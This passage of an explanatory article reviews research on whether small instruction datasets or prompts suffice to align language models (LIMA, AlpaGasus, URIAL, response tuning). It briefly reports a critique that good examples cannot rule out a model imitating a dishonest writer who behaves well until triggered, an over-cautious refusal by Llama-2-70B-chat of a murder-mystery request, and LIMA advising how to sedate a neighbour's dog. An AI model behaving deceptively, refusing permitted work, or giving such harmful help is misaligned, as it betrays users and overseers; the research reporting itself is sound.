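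In other areas the model needed hardly any labels. More than 96% of the training data was in English, and very little involved code, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. Ouyang and colleagues considered this important because people can't supervise a model on every task it performs.

OpenAI did not report how InstructGPT's performance changed with the number of labels. The earlier projects suggest that the number needed depends on the task, since 5,000 labels were as good as 20,000 for cheerful prose, while the reward model for summaries was still improving slowly at 64,000. The totals OpenAI chose to collect are an upper limit on what InstructGPT's results required. To find the lower limit, OpenAI would have had to train GPT-3 again on, say, 1,000 of the 13,000 demonstrations and ask the same labellers to compare the two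 models.

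## Can 1,000 examples make a good assistant?

In May 2023, Zhou and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, ran nearly the experiment OpenAI had left out. They made LIMA (short for "less is more for alignment") from 1,000 demonstrations alone, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They had people compare it with the commercial chatbots of the day.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

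Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment to test the claim that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means training a model to respond as its users want. A base model can continue any of the quarrels, adverts, exam papers and patient explanations found on the web. On this view, tuning mostly teaches it to stick to the patient explanations.

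They inferred that if alignment is largely about style, one could "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model with "a rather small set of examples".

Neither statement is precise, because "almost entirely" has no number attached and "sufficiently" has no stated standard. Other researchers have since tried to formalize the hypothesis. Testing the corollary is also better at counting against the hypothesis than at supporting it. If 1,000 examples had produced a bad assistant, that would have cast serious doubt on the hypothesis. A good assistant is weaker evidence in its favour, because a model might also learn a new skill quickly from a few examples, or a larger dataset might teach things that the small one can't.

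### Choosing the examples

The researchers selected 750 examples from the web, wrote 200 and adapted 50. They wanted the prompts to be as varied as possible and the responses to sound as if one helpful assistant had written them all.

Stack Exchange has 179 question-and-answer sites, each on a separate topic. The researchers dropped five niche sites, split the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on everything else, and took 200 examples from each group. They evened out the sampling so that the largest sites, such as the one on programming, wouldn't dominate. Within a site, they took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense alone, and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. They then automatically removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, discarded those that referred to other answers, and stripped out links and images.

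For wikiHow, the researchers picked one of 19 categories at random and then an article within it. They used the title as the prompt and the article as the response, changing the usual opening "This article" to "The following answer". Because Reddit users often vote for jokes and sarcasm over help, the researchers went through popular posts there by hand and chose 150 stories and poems from a creative writing forum.

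They also split themselves into two groups, A and B, and each group wrote 250 prompts based on their own interests or those of their friends. They used 200 of group A's prompts for the handwritten training examples and the other 50 to choose between versions of the model. They began many of the handwritten answers by acknowledging the question, because early experiments suggested that a consistent format helped. Thirteen of the training prompts are requests for something harmful or offensive, and the answers to these are full or partial refusals that include the reason.

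The final test used 230 of Group B's prompts, left after the researchers removed some problematic ones, plus 70 questions from Reddit. Using two groups was meant to keep the test independent of the training data, but it only partly worked. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that there had been "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, which left shared assumptions that are visible in the data. About three quarters of the test prompts therefore came from close colleagues of the people who had written the training examples, and LIMA might have done worse on prompts from strangers.

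### Training, and picking a winner by hand

The base model was LLaMa 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters. The researchers trained it for 15 passes through the data in batches of 32 examples, so each pass took about 31 weight updates.

Developers usually decide when to stop training by checking how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. If its predictions get worse, the model is probably memorising its training data. This check was misleading for LIMA, because as training went on, the model got worse at predicting 2,000 unseen Stack Exchange answers while ChatGPT's ratings of the model's responses rose. The researchers therefore chose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data, after only about 160 to 310 updates.

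The researchers chose the version of LIMA whose answers came closest to what they wanted. This is a reasonable way to build a good model, but it makes 1,000 demonstrations look slightly more effective than they are. The researchers mention no such selection for the Alpaca model they trained for comparison.

### The comparison with five chatbots

LIMA and five other models each produced one response to each of the 300 test prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's, imagining that they had asked the question, and chose the better one or said that neither was significantly better. One of the other models was LIMA's base model, LLaMa 65B, tuned instead on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The other four were commercial models: OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers collected these models' responses in April 2023, so the results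 compare LIMA with the first generation of commercial chatbots, not current ones.

The abstract reports that LIMA's responses were equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. These figures count every tie in LIMA's favour. *MetaAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to this and gave the wins and losses separately.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Rival better | LIMA equal or better |
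|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |

Excluding ties, people preferred LIMA's response to GPT-4's in 24% of comparisons. The critic treated ties as preferences the workers thought too weak to report, and estimated that LIMA would have won 29% if they had been forced to choose. By the same method, it would have won 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. LIMA did respectably for a model trained on 1,000 examples, but it clearly lost to the two best models, GPT-4 and Claude.

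One commenter on the post thought the criticism overstated, because GPT-4 was the best model available and competing with it at all meant competing with the state of the art. This is a fair point about how good LIMA was, but the comparisons do little to test the hypothesis, because GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 were all built on different base models. LIMA could have lost to GPT-4 because it had a weaker base or because it had less tuning, and beaten DaVinci003 for the opposite reasons.

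Zhou and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the results show the importance of pretraining relative to large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. To test the claim about reinforcement learning, they would have needed to apply it to LLaMa 65B and compare the result with LIMA. Only the Alpaca comparison uses the same base model for both systems, and in it LIMA, which was trained on the smaller dataset, won twice as often as Alpaca.

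### Closer checks

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They judged 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, while six failed to follow the prompt. Of the 50 prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format, such as advice or a letter. The researchers added 13 more prompts to the remaining seven to test LIMA on unfamiliar requests. LIMA gave excellent responses to nine of these 20 and failed on four. One request was for a George Carlin-style comedy routine about a power company. Another was to order a pizza, and LIMA responded with a placeholder for a link and a note that it couldn't place the order without a credit card.

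The LIMA paper took the similar failure rates, 12% and 20%, as a sign that LIMA generalises well. But with only 20 prompts, the true failure rate for unfamiliar requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

LIMA did worse on sensitive prompts, responding safely to 24 of the 30 in the test set. It handled only six of the ten with malicious intent safely. It refused to give out a celebrity's home address, but it did badly when the malicious intent was only implied. When a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural, LIMA recommended a sedating antihistamine and explained how to give it.

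The model thus learned something about refusing from thirteen refusals, but not enough for a public product. It is hard to conclude more because the researchers gave no safety results for the rivals, even though every rival had answered the 30 prompts as part of the test set. *MetaAI* also objects that most of the prompts came from the researchers themselves. Even if researchers can't break their own system, other people might.

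The critic also argued on theoretical grounds that tuning on a few good examples can't make a model safe. A base model can imitate many kinds of writer, including dishonest ones who behave well until something triggers bad behavior. Good examples are just as consistent with such a writer as with an honest one, so training on them can't rule out the dishonest one.

A reply in the thread *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* pointed out that the hypothesis was never presented as ruling anything out. The critic answered that the criticism was aimed at the corollary about small datasets, and conceded that nobody had defined "sufficiently". If responding safely 80% of the time is sufficient, LIMA passes. Another commenter observed that the share of good responses is the wrong measure of safety, since a system that gives a disastrous answer once in 300 tries is dangerous.

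The theoretical argument seems to be against relying on imitation at any scale, not just against LIMA. If every demonstration shows good behaviour, 50,000 of them are as consistent with the dishonest writer as 1,000 are. The critic thought reinforcement learning could in principle avoid this problem.

### The missing benchmarks

*MetaAI* also criticized the LIMA paper for reporting no results on standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Its readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One thought human judgement was better than most benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. Another said MMLU measures capability, which alignment training was unlikely to improve.

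The second reply strengthens the complaint. The hypothesis is that tuning adds almost no knowledge, so comparing MMLU scores before and after tuning would have tested it more directly than a preference study could. Other researchers later ran such tests.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tuned Llama-2-7B, a smaller and newer Meta model, on LIMA's examples. Its MMLU score rose from 46.6% to 46.7%, compared with 47.0% after tuning on all of Alpaca. Neither dataset taught the model much about academic subjects, as the hypothesis predicts. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, LIMA's examples raised the score from 39.0% to 48.5%, while Alpaca's raised it only to 40.3%. All these models had the same pretraining, so Zhao and colleagues attribute such differences to how well tuning teaches a model to approach a task.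 They left out another benchmark, HellaSwag, after finding some of LIMA's wikiHow examples in its test questions.

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) got a less favourable result with MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open base models from MosaicML. They compared LIMA's examples with two larger datasets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples, which mostly have short, factual answers. The models tuned on LIMA did better with GPT-4 as the judge, but worse on a collection of 34 benchmarks.

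However, the larger datasets' advantage didn't come from their size. When Jha and colleagues drew a random 1,000 to 5,000 examples from them, the resulting models did about as well on the benchmarks as models tuned on the full sets, but GPT-4 now rated them poorly. Mixing 1,000 of these examples with LIMA's 1,000 produced models that did well on both kinds of test. A few thousand examples were enough for either kind of test, provided they resembled it. This fits the hypothesis quite well, but it also suggests that a single set of 1,000 examples won't be enough for everything.

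### What 36 extra examples did

LIMA also struggled with multi-turn conversations. Its 1,000 training examples each consist of one prompt and one response, so none of them showed how to continue a conversation. In ten live conversations, the model could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of them it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges.

The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, edited another 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange, and trained LLaMa 65B again on all 1,030 examples. They repeated the ten conversations with the same opening prompts. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. The new model was significantly better in seven of the conversations and tied in three.

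An early version of LIMA also often made mistakes when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. The researchers added six examples with structural requirements, including a product page with set headings. Afterwards, the model could write a marketing plan with five required sections, although none of its examples was a marketing plan. The researchers tried only a few such prompts and reported no score.

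Zhou and colleagues see the improvement in dialogue as strong support for their hypothesis, since 30 examples could hardly have taught a model to converse from scratch. That seems right. But the same result shows that the original 1,000 examples weren't enough, because they lacked enough of a particular kind of example. Somebody had to talk to the model, notice what it did badly and write examples to fix it. The researchers named the mental effort of writing such examples as the main limitation of their approach. They also noted that LIMA sometimes gave weak answers because of adversarial prompts or unlucky sampling.

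### Was careful curation the cause?

The paper's title suggests that a small, carefully chosen dataset is better than a large one. To find out why, the researchers ran three experiments with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. ChatGPT rated the helpfulness of the model's responses from 1 to 6.

- **Diversity.** A model tuned on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored significantly higher than one tuned on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions.
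- **Quality.** Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the score by half a point compared with 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Quantity.** Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold made no difference.

These results are suggestive, but Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in much more than the variety of their prompts, as the researchers acknowledge. The quantity experiment added more examples from one source, so it doesn't show what adding new kinds of examples would do. ChatGPT's grading instructions also reserved the top mark for responses with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so scores may stop rising once a model has learned to format its answers, even if more data is still making those answers more accurate.

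Later work tested small datasets that people had not carefully selected. For *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples for accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. On four sets of test prompts, GPT-4 judged models tuned on this subset to be better than models tuned on all of Alpaca. Three people who compared responses to 160 prompts also preferred the smaller dataset, with 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. Models tuned on the subset also beat models tuned on 9,000 examples chosen at random.

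So a program can do much of the curation. The AlpaGasus results don't support a general preference for small datasets, though. When Chen and colleagues trained on 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 of their selected examples, the model trained on 9,000 was the best, and about 6,000 were needed to match the full Alpaca dataset. Filtering helped because it removed bad data, of which Alpaca has plenty, including wrong and empty answers. But it also removed 88% of the programming examples, compared with 82% of examples overall, and the resulting model showed no advantage at writing code. On MMLU, the smaller model scored 38.8% when tuned on the selected examples and 40.9% when tuned on the full dataset.

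Zhao and colleagues tried a much cruder method, selecting the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-2-7B trained on these examples beat the same base model trained on LIMA's dataset in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. It beat the version trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had scored highest by 67.7% to 15.8%, and the version trained on all of Alpaca by 72.4% to 15.2%. Results were similar with PaLM 2, a Google model, as the judge.

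The 1,000 longest model-written responses had beaten a set that researchers had carefully selected and written. Yet ChatGPT gave most of those 1,000 responses a score of 3.5, well below AlpaGasus's cut-off. Selecting by length and selecting by ChatGPT's score produced almost entirely different sets of examples, and both improved on the full dataset.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the model judges simply preferred long answers. Responses from their model, tuned on the longest examples, averaged 225 tokens, and those from the LIMA-tuned model averaged 212, so length can't explain much of the difference between those two. The models tuned on Alpaca and AlpaGasus wrote far shorter answers, so the researchers made them write at least 150 tokens. The judges still preferred the model tuned on the longest examples. This control is rather unfair, since a model forced to continue after finishing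 its answer will probably ramble. But the preference also held when the researchers used prompts to even out the lengths, and human evaluators told to ignore length preferred their model to the Alpaca model in 71% of 425 judgements. The researchers did not ask people to compare it with the LIMA-tuned model.

Their MT-Bench scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, give some idea of how much selection matters. All six models started from Llama-2-7B.

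| Training examples | Number | Average response, in tokens | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest from Alpaca | 1,000 | not reported | 1.78 |
| Highest-scored from Alpaca | 1,000 | 64 | 3.63 |
| Random from Alpaca | 1,000 | not reported | 3.74 |
| All of Alpaca | 52,000 | 51 | 3.74 |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 531 | 3.95 |
| Longest from Alpaca | 1,000 | 257 | 3.96 |

A random 1,000 examples did exactly as well as all 52,000. Examples with the shortest responses gave very poor results, but otherwise the choice of examples changed the score by only about a third of a point. On this test, almost any 1,000 examples of reasonable length would have worked without careful curation.

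The exact ranking is not reliable. When the larger Llama-2-13B was tuned on each dataset, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the LIMA model to those of the model tuned on the longest examples by 44.3% to 36.2%. The full Alpaca had the highest MT-Bench score of the four unmodified datasets tested on Llama-2-13B. None of the smaller models was especially good, either. On a later version of AlpacaEval, the Llama-2-7B models tuned on LIMA and on all of Alpaca each won 2.74% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

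The ranking also depends on the training settings. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) repeated the comparison between LIMA's data and the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples under 16 combinations of settings, all similar to ones in published papers. LIMA's data looked better under some combinations and the longest examples under others. Many earlier studies had trained for only three passes through 1,000 examples. Training for 15 worked much better, so those studies may have been comparing undertrained models. Moon and colleagues thought the longest examples were arguably better at the best settings they found.

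*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls it a recurring finding that small, carefully curated datasets can rival or exceed large, weakly filtered ones. The qualifier "weakly filtered" is important because much of the evidence comes from Alpaca, a dataset that is easy to improve by removing examples.

Selecting examples helps less when the large dataset is already varied or good. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested methods that use a model's own scores to choose examples from two very large collections. Few did significantly better than random selection, and variety mattered more than quality. *RAISE* (2025) includes a similar test on the Tülu 3 data, which is higher quality than Alpaca. No method of choosing 1% of the examples beat training on all of them, and with 5% the best two methods did only slightly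 better than the full dataset.

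## Can a model follow instructions without instruction tuning?

If almost any 1,000 examples of reasonable length produce a passable assistant, the base model must learn most of what it needs in pretraining. Two groups tested how much of the instruction data they could remove. Lin and colleagues put just three examples in the prompt and did no instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on answers without the requests, then on a single kind of task, and finally replaced training with three handwritten rules.

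### Comparing two models token by token

Lin and colleagues first tested what tuning had changed by comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had made with instruction tuning and RLHF. One of their examples is a question whose answer is the Chihuahua. The test has four steps.

1. The tuned model answers the question, always choosing its most probable next token. Its answer opens with "Thank you for asking! The".
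2. The researchers give the base model the same question and the tuned model's answer up to some point, such as the word before "Chihuahua".
3. The base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researchers look up where the tuned model's choice comes in that ranking.
4. They repeat this for every token in the answer.

A token counts as unshifted if the base model ranks it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. "Chihuahua" was unshifted, as were most of the words about the breed's weight and length.

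Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens ranked first under the base model, and 92.2% ranked in the top three. The remaining 7.8% were mostly words that set the tone or organise the answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Lin and colleagues found much the same with Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, two models that had instruction tuning but no RLHF. Each tuned model differed most from its base model at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's token was on average among the base model's top five.

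Many of the differences are harmless. In an answer about who created Superman, the tuned model had written "two American comic book" and gave "artists" a 48% probability of coming next and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and ranked "artists" third.

Lin and colleagues took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. This evidence is more direct than LIMA's win rates because it compares a tuned model with its own base model.

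### A few tokens can decide an answer

At every step of this test, the base model predicts the next token from the tuned model's text, including the polite opening, so it never has to write an answer itself. On its own, it might follow the question with five more questions and never reach a sentence where "Chihuahua" is the obvious next word. If its first choice differs from the tuned model's at 22.3% of positions, it would choose a different token at about 45 places in a 200-token answer. After the first of these, the test no longer shows what the base model would have written.

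The two models also had different prompts. The chat model received its official system prompt, with instructions to be helpful, safe and honest, while the base model received only a template with headings for the query and the answer. That difference, rather than tuning, may explain some of the shifted tokens.

A more serious problem is that counting tokens treats every token as equally important. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could still be very hard to work out which of the other 5% to change, and how.

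In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) kept the internal layers of a base Llama-2 model fixed and trained only its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, to imitate the chat model. They reasoned that this could change the style of the model's answers but couldn't improve its reasoning. They then asked for the total price of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen small cheesecakes at $55.

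The base model added the three prices and answered $203. The restyled model set out the steps as the chat model did and correctly found $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Even when given the chat model's correct working, the base model ranked 8 as the most likely first digit of the total. The difference affects very few tokens, but it makes the answer wrong.

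However, restyling raised Llama-2-7B's score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. Across this model and the 13-billion-parameter version, restyling recovered an average of 58% of the gain from tuning. A model that writes out its steps gets more answers right, so style and ability are hard to separate here.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, measured the effect of a few tokens by swapping them between Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The test problems came from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed strongly. Swapping about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the other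 direction, about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%, even though most of these tokens looked sensible.

At positions where the two models disagreed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues' method would have labelled nearly all of these decisive tokens "unshifted" or "marginal". A token's rank is therefore a poor guide to its importance. However, this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, and *Sparse but Critical* also reports that supervised tuning changed far more positions.

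A related experiment gives more support to Lin and colleagues' conclusion. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had a large base model write answers, but whenever the probability of its most likely next token fell below a threshold, a small tuned model supplied one word before the base model continued. With Llama-2, the large base model alone solved 10.0% of GSM8K problems and the small tuned model solved 25.5%. Together they solved 46.2%, nearly as many as the large model's chat version (48.5%), although the small model supplied only about a tenth of the tokens.

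In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys tried out for a basketball team, 26 got called back, and the model had to work out how many didn't make the team. The base model answered 21 straight away. When the small model supplied openings such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17. The small model was too weak to have done most of the mathematics, so the large base model must already have had much of the skill but needed help to start using it.

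### A prompt of 1,011 tokens

Lin and colleagues asked whether a prompt could supply that help. Their method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Han had tried something similar a few months earlier in *In-Context Alignment* (2023), but retrieved about nine examples for each request, whereas URIAL puts the same text in front of every request.

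The prompt begins with a system prompt that Lin and colleagues adapted from Llama-2-chat's. It describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant whose answers are well structured, detailed and engaging. Three requests with answers follow:

- how to torture a friend who stole some money, which the answer declines before suggesting that the user talk to somebody or go to the police
- how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating their rights
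- what some common types of renewable energy are

The second and third answers greet the user, give a numbered list and end by offering more help. The researchers chose this style after noticing that people often disliked a base model's answers even when the facts were right. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens, or 671 words.

The test of URIAL used 1,000 prompts from existing datasets. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The base model Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a plain template, 3.18 with ordinary examples, 3.72 with examples retrieved from a collection of 800,000, and 4.33 with URIAL. Its chat version averaged 4.47. Most of the chat version's lead over the base model with URIAL was in safety, and the base model scored slightly higher on helpfulness.

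With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned version. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, against 4.67 for its chat version, and still scored 4.62 when URIAL used a single example. When people compared answers to 100 of the prompts, they rated most pairs as ties (71% for Mistral-7B and 75% for Llama-2-70B). In the remaining pairs, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

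These scores probably overstate URIAL's performance somewhat. Its system prompt tells the model to give structured, detailed and engaging answers, and three of the five grades for ordinary requests were for clarity, depth and engagement. The tuned models also had faults that better tuning might have avoided, so beating them doesn't show that tuning is unnecessary. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery on the grounds that the topic was harmful. Mistral-Instruct denied that Facebook had changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL correctly named Meta.

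Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and agents that act over many steps might still need tuning. Chen, Perin and colleagues' results on GSM8K support this for mathematics. URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's score only from 3.7% to 4.9% and Llama-2-13B's from 6.6% to 17.7%, while the chat versions scored 23.0% and 32.4%.

### A second test of URIAL

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who ran the experiments with Alpaca's longest responses, then tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of Lin and colleagues' prompts. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compares nine base models using URIAL with their official tuned versions. The table shows five of these pairs, scored on a scale of 1 to 10.

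| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned | Average: URIAL | Average: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

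URIAL had the lower average score for all nine models. It scored higher on first turns only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had also used. Their favourable result seems to have depended partly on which models were available in 2023. Developers' tuning improved a great deal between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and a fixed prompt did not match that improvement.

The largest losses came on second turns. URIAL's prompt, like LIMA's original training data, contains only single-turn conversations. Adding a second turn to each of URIAL's three examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's only from 5.55 to 5.68.

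URIAL's success also came partly from the decoding settings, which control how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized tokens that had already appeared. With these settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns, compared with 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. More random settings hurt the base model badly but made little difference to the tuned one. Tuning therefore seems to also make a model's less probable choices safer to use, which a test of only the tuned model's top choices can't detect.

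Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with tuning on the same examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality examples written with the help of GPT-4. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods did equally well on first turns with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best result. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples.

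However, adding more single-turn examples to the prompt made the base model worse at follow-up questions, until it did worse than with no examples. Tuning on the same examples made it better. A prompt can therefore replace a small tuning dataset if users ask only one question, but it generalizes less well than tuning does to a kind of exchange that the examples don't include.

### Training on answers alone

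Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of URIAL's examples matter. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on first turns with no examples and 6.99 with all three. With only the three answers, it still scored 6.94. With only the questions, its score fell to 5.90, and when each answer was paired with the wrong question, it fell to 5.04. The model seems to have needed to see good answers, but hardly needed to be shown how answers relate to questions.

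Hewitt and colleagues found the same when they trained the weights. They replaced every instruction with an empty string, so that the usual loss became

loss = (1/k) × Σ −log p(response | empty string)

Response tuning trains a model on responses, such as recipes, advice and explanations, without the requests they answer. The researchers tuned a base model on LIMA's responses alone, then used AlpacaEval's model judge to compare it with the same base model tuned on the full request-response pairs.

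Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the base model. The figures were 43.7% and 4.7% for OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining.

The training data might still have contained hints. The template labels the two sides of the conversation "user" and "assistant", which could make the model respond as in a chat transcript. When the letters A and B replaced these words, response-tuned Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time. Some of LIMA's responses also begin by restating the question, which would partly restore the missing instruction. After GPT-4 rewrote the 99 such responses it found among the 1,030, response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of the time.

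*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024), separate work from the same period, reports similar results with four newer base models and three datasets. Human raters found 84% of the answers from the response-tuned Gemma-2-2B acceptable and 90% of those from the response-tuned Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the datasets.

An and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving out the instructions. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of them after response tuning and 77% after ordinary instruction tuning. One request was for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model wrote reasonable questions but put the keywords first and used commas. Training on pairs of instructions and responses appears to teach a model to follow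 such details more closely.

Models even learned to refuse unsafe requests from responses alone. An and colleagues mixed 100 to 500 refusals of unsafe requests into 1,000 ordinary responses and left out the users' requests. The resulting models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on requests and responses together, although they needed more refusals in the training data. They didn't refuse harmless requests noticeably more often. Each refusal explained the rule behind it, so the training data did contain information about what to refuse, but the models still had to identify which requests the rule covered.

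### What the base model already knows

Response tuning could only work if the base model already connected requests with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues checked this with pairs from Alpaca's training data. They took an instruction, its own response and a response to some other instruction, and asked whether

p(own response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

A model that guessed at random which response belonged to the instruction would pass the test about half the time. Base Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time, and after tuning on LIMA it passed 77.4% of the time. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after, so tuning did not improve this ability in either model.

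A base model can pass this test and still answer badly, because both responses may be very improbable. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives the recipe a probability of one in a billion, a biography one in a trillion, and a request for a cake recipe one in a thousand. The model ranks the recipe above the biography but will produce another request much more often than either. Response tuning makes anything in the style of an answer more probable, including the recipe and the biography. The recipe then becomes the most probable of the three, because the model already ranked it above the biography.

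This explains the 43% win rate well, but the test is easy. The wrong response is usually about a completely different subject, so a model can pass by matching topics. It could rank a tiramisu recipe above a biography without being able to tell a good recipe from a bad one. The result is good evidence that pretraining teaches which kind of answer belongs to which request, perhaps from question-and-answer pages on the web, but not about the quality of those answers.

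### Poems, mathematics and chess

The response tuning results suggested that a model has to see what good answers in general look like. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training on datasets that each covered one narrow task, with answers that would be wrong for most requests. They again measured win rates against the same base model tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
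|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Mathematics problems with worked solutions | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Titles with poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short requests with Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Names of dishes with recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Players' ratings with chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, a model trained only on poems explained in prose that the names generally came from geographical features or early settlers. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, as did every recipe in its training data, and then listed states and the origins of their names. The mathematics model often ended ordinary answers with four hash signs and a number, which is how GSM8K marks a final result. It wrote full GSM8K-style solutions only for questions that closely resembled its training problems.

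The exception was the model trained on chess games, which answered the question about the states, and almost everything else, with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is because chess games begin in so few ways. A model that has learned to start nearly every response with "1. e4" is already producing a chess game before the request can influence the output.

Another possible reason is that a pair of chess ratings is hardly a request, whereas in the other four datasets a person names something in English, such as a poem, a recipe or a solution, and gets it. Those four datasets still show instruction following, though each has only one kind of instruction. The experiment therefore shows that training data can be very narrow in subject, but not that any text will do.

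Even the best of these models lost about 70% of its comparisons, and its LIMA-tuned opponent was itself weak. Still, most of them had clearly stopped behaving like base models. Hewitt and colleagues warn that a company tuning a model only to write code, for example, may accidentally make a general chatbot, and should test its safety accordingly.

### Three handwritten rules

If such different kinds of training have similar effects, perhaps the change they make is a simple one. Hewitt and colleagues tried to write it down. They left Llama-2-7B's weights alone and multiplied its probability for each next token by a factor from a short program:

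p(token) ∝ p_base(token) × e^score(token)

A score of 0 leaves a token's relative chance unchanged, a score of 1 multiplies it by about 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150. Three rules determine the scores.
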